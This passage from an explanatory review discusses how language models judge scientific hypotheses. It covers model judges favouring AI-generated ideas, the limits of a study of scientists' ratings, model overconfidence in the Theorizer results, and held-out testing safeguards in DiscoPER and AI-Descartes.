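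The models also favored AI-generated ideas over the authors' own hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 gave them average novelty scores of 7.30 and 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. This matters for Co-Scientist, which did better than experts' best guesses on 15 problems when Gottweis and colleagues scored both with the system's own tournament ratings. A language-model judge may have preferred the system's ideas for reasons unrelated to their quality, a problem the laboratory results don't have.

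The study has important limits, most of which Bao and colleagues state themselves:

- They tested general-purpose models that made a single attempt, not systems like Co-Scientist that criticize and revise their ideas.
- The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.
- The human authors had experience and preliminary results that the models lacked, so the comparison of null hypotheses wasn't between equals.
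- Most of the papers were in biology and medicine.
- The scientists only said which ideas they would be willing to pursue, and the study did not follow what they then did.

The scientists also rated only AI-generated hypotheses, so their ratings cannot show whether human ones would have scored higher. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and newer models may be better judges.

A system trained to imitate these scientists' preferences could learn to reject unfamiliar ideas along with bad ones. The probability that a hypothesis was true affected the scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas even when they rated them just as highly.

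Theorizer provides some evidence about how well a model judges its own ideas. Jansen and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that each of its laws was true. For new laws produced from memory, the average estimate was 67 percent, but only 34 percent of the relevant evidence in later papers supported them. When the model had access to papers, its average estimate for new laws was 76 percent, and 61 percent of the evidence supported them. The model was slightly too cautious about laws designed for accuracy. These comparisons are rough, since the later papers contained evidence on only 34 of the 799 new laws produced from memory. But they suggest that a model can be most overconfident when it has the least information.

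It therefore seems unwise to let a language model decide by itself whether its hypothesis has failed. Zhao and colleagues avoid this in DiscoPER, a program that looks for patterns in a dataset, writes each hypothesis as code, and tests it on one part of the data. It accepts the hypothesis only if the effect is also large enough and statistically significant in another part, which it can use only once per hypothesis. In a test on wildlife observations, 72.7 percent of its hypotheses passed.

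This safeguard is imperfect because the held-out data influence later hypotheses. DiscoPER periodically reviews which hypotheses have passed or failed and uses the results to decide what to propose next. Testing the final hypotheses on new observations would solve this.

AI-Descartes tests its formulas more strictly than a language model that rates its own work, because a counterexample from its theorem prover counts against a formula however plausible it sounds. But the program never discards an axiom, and Planck's formula required discarding one.
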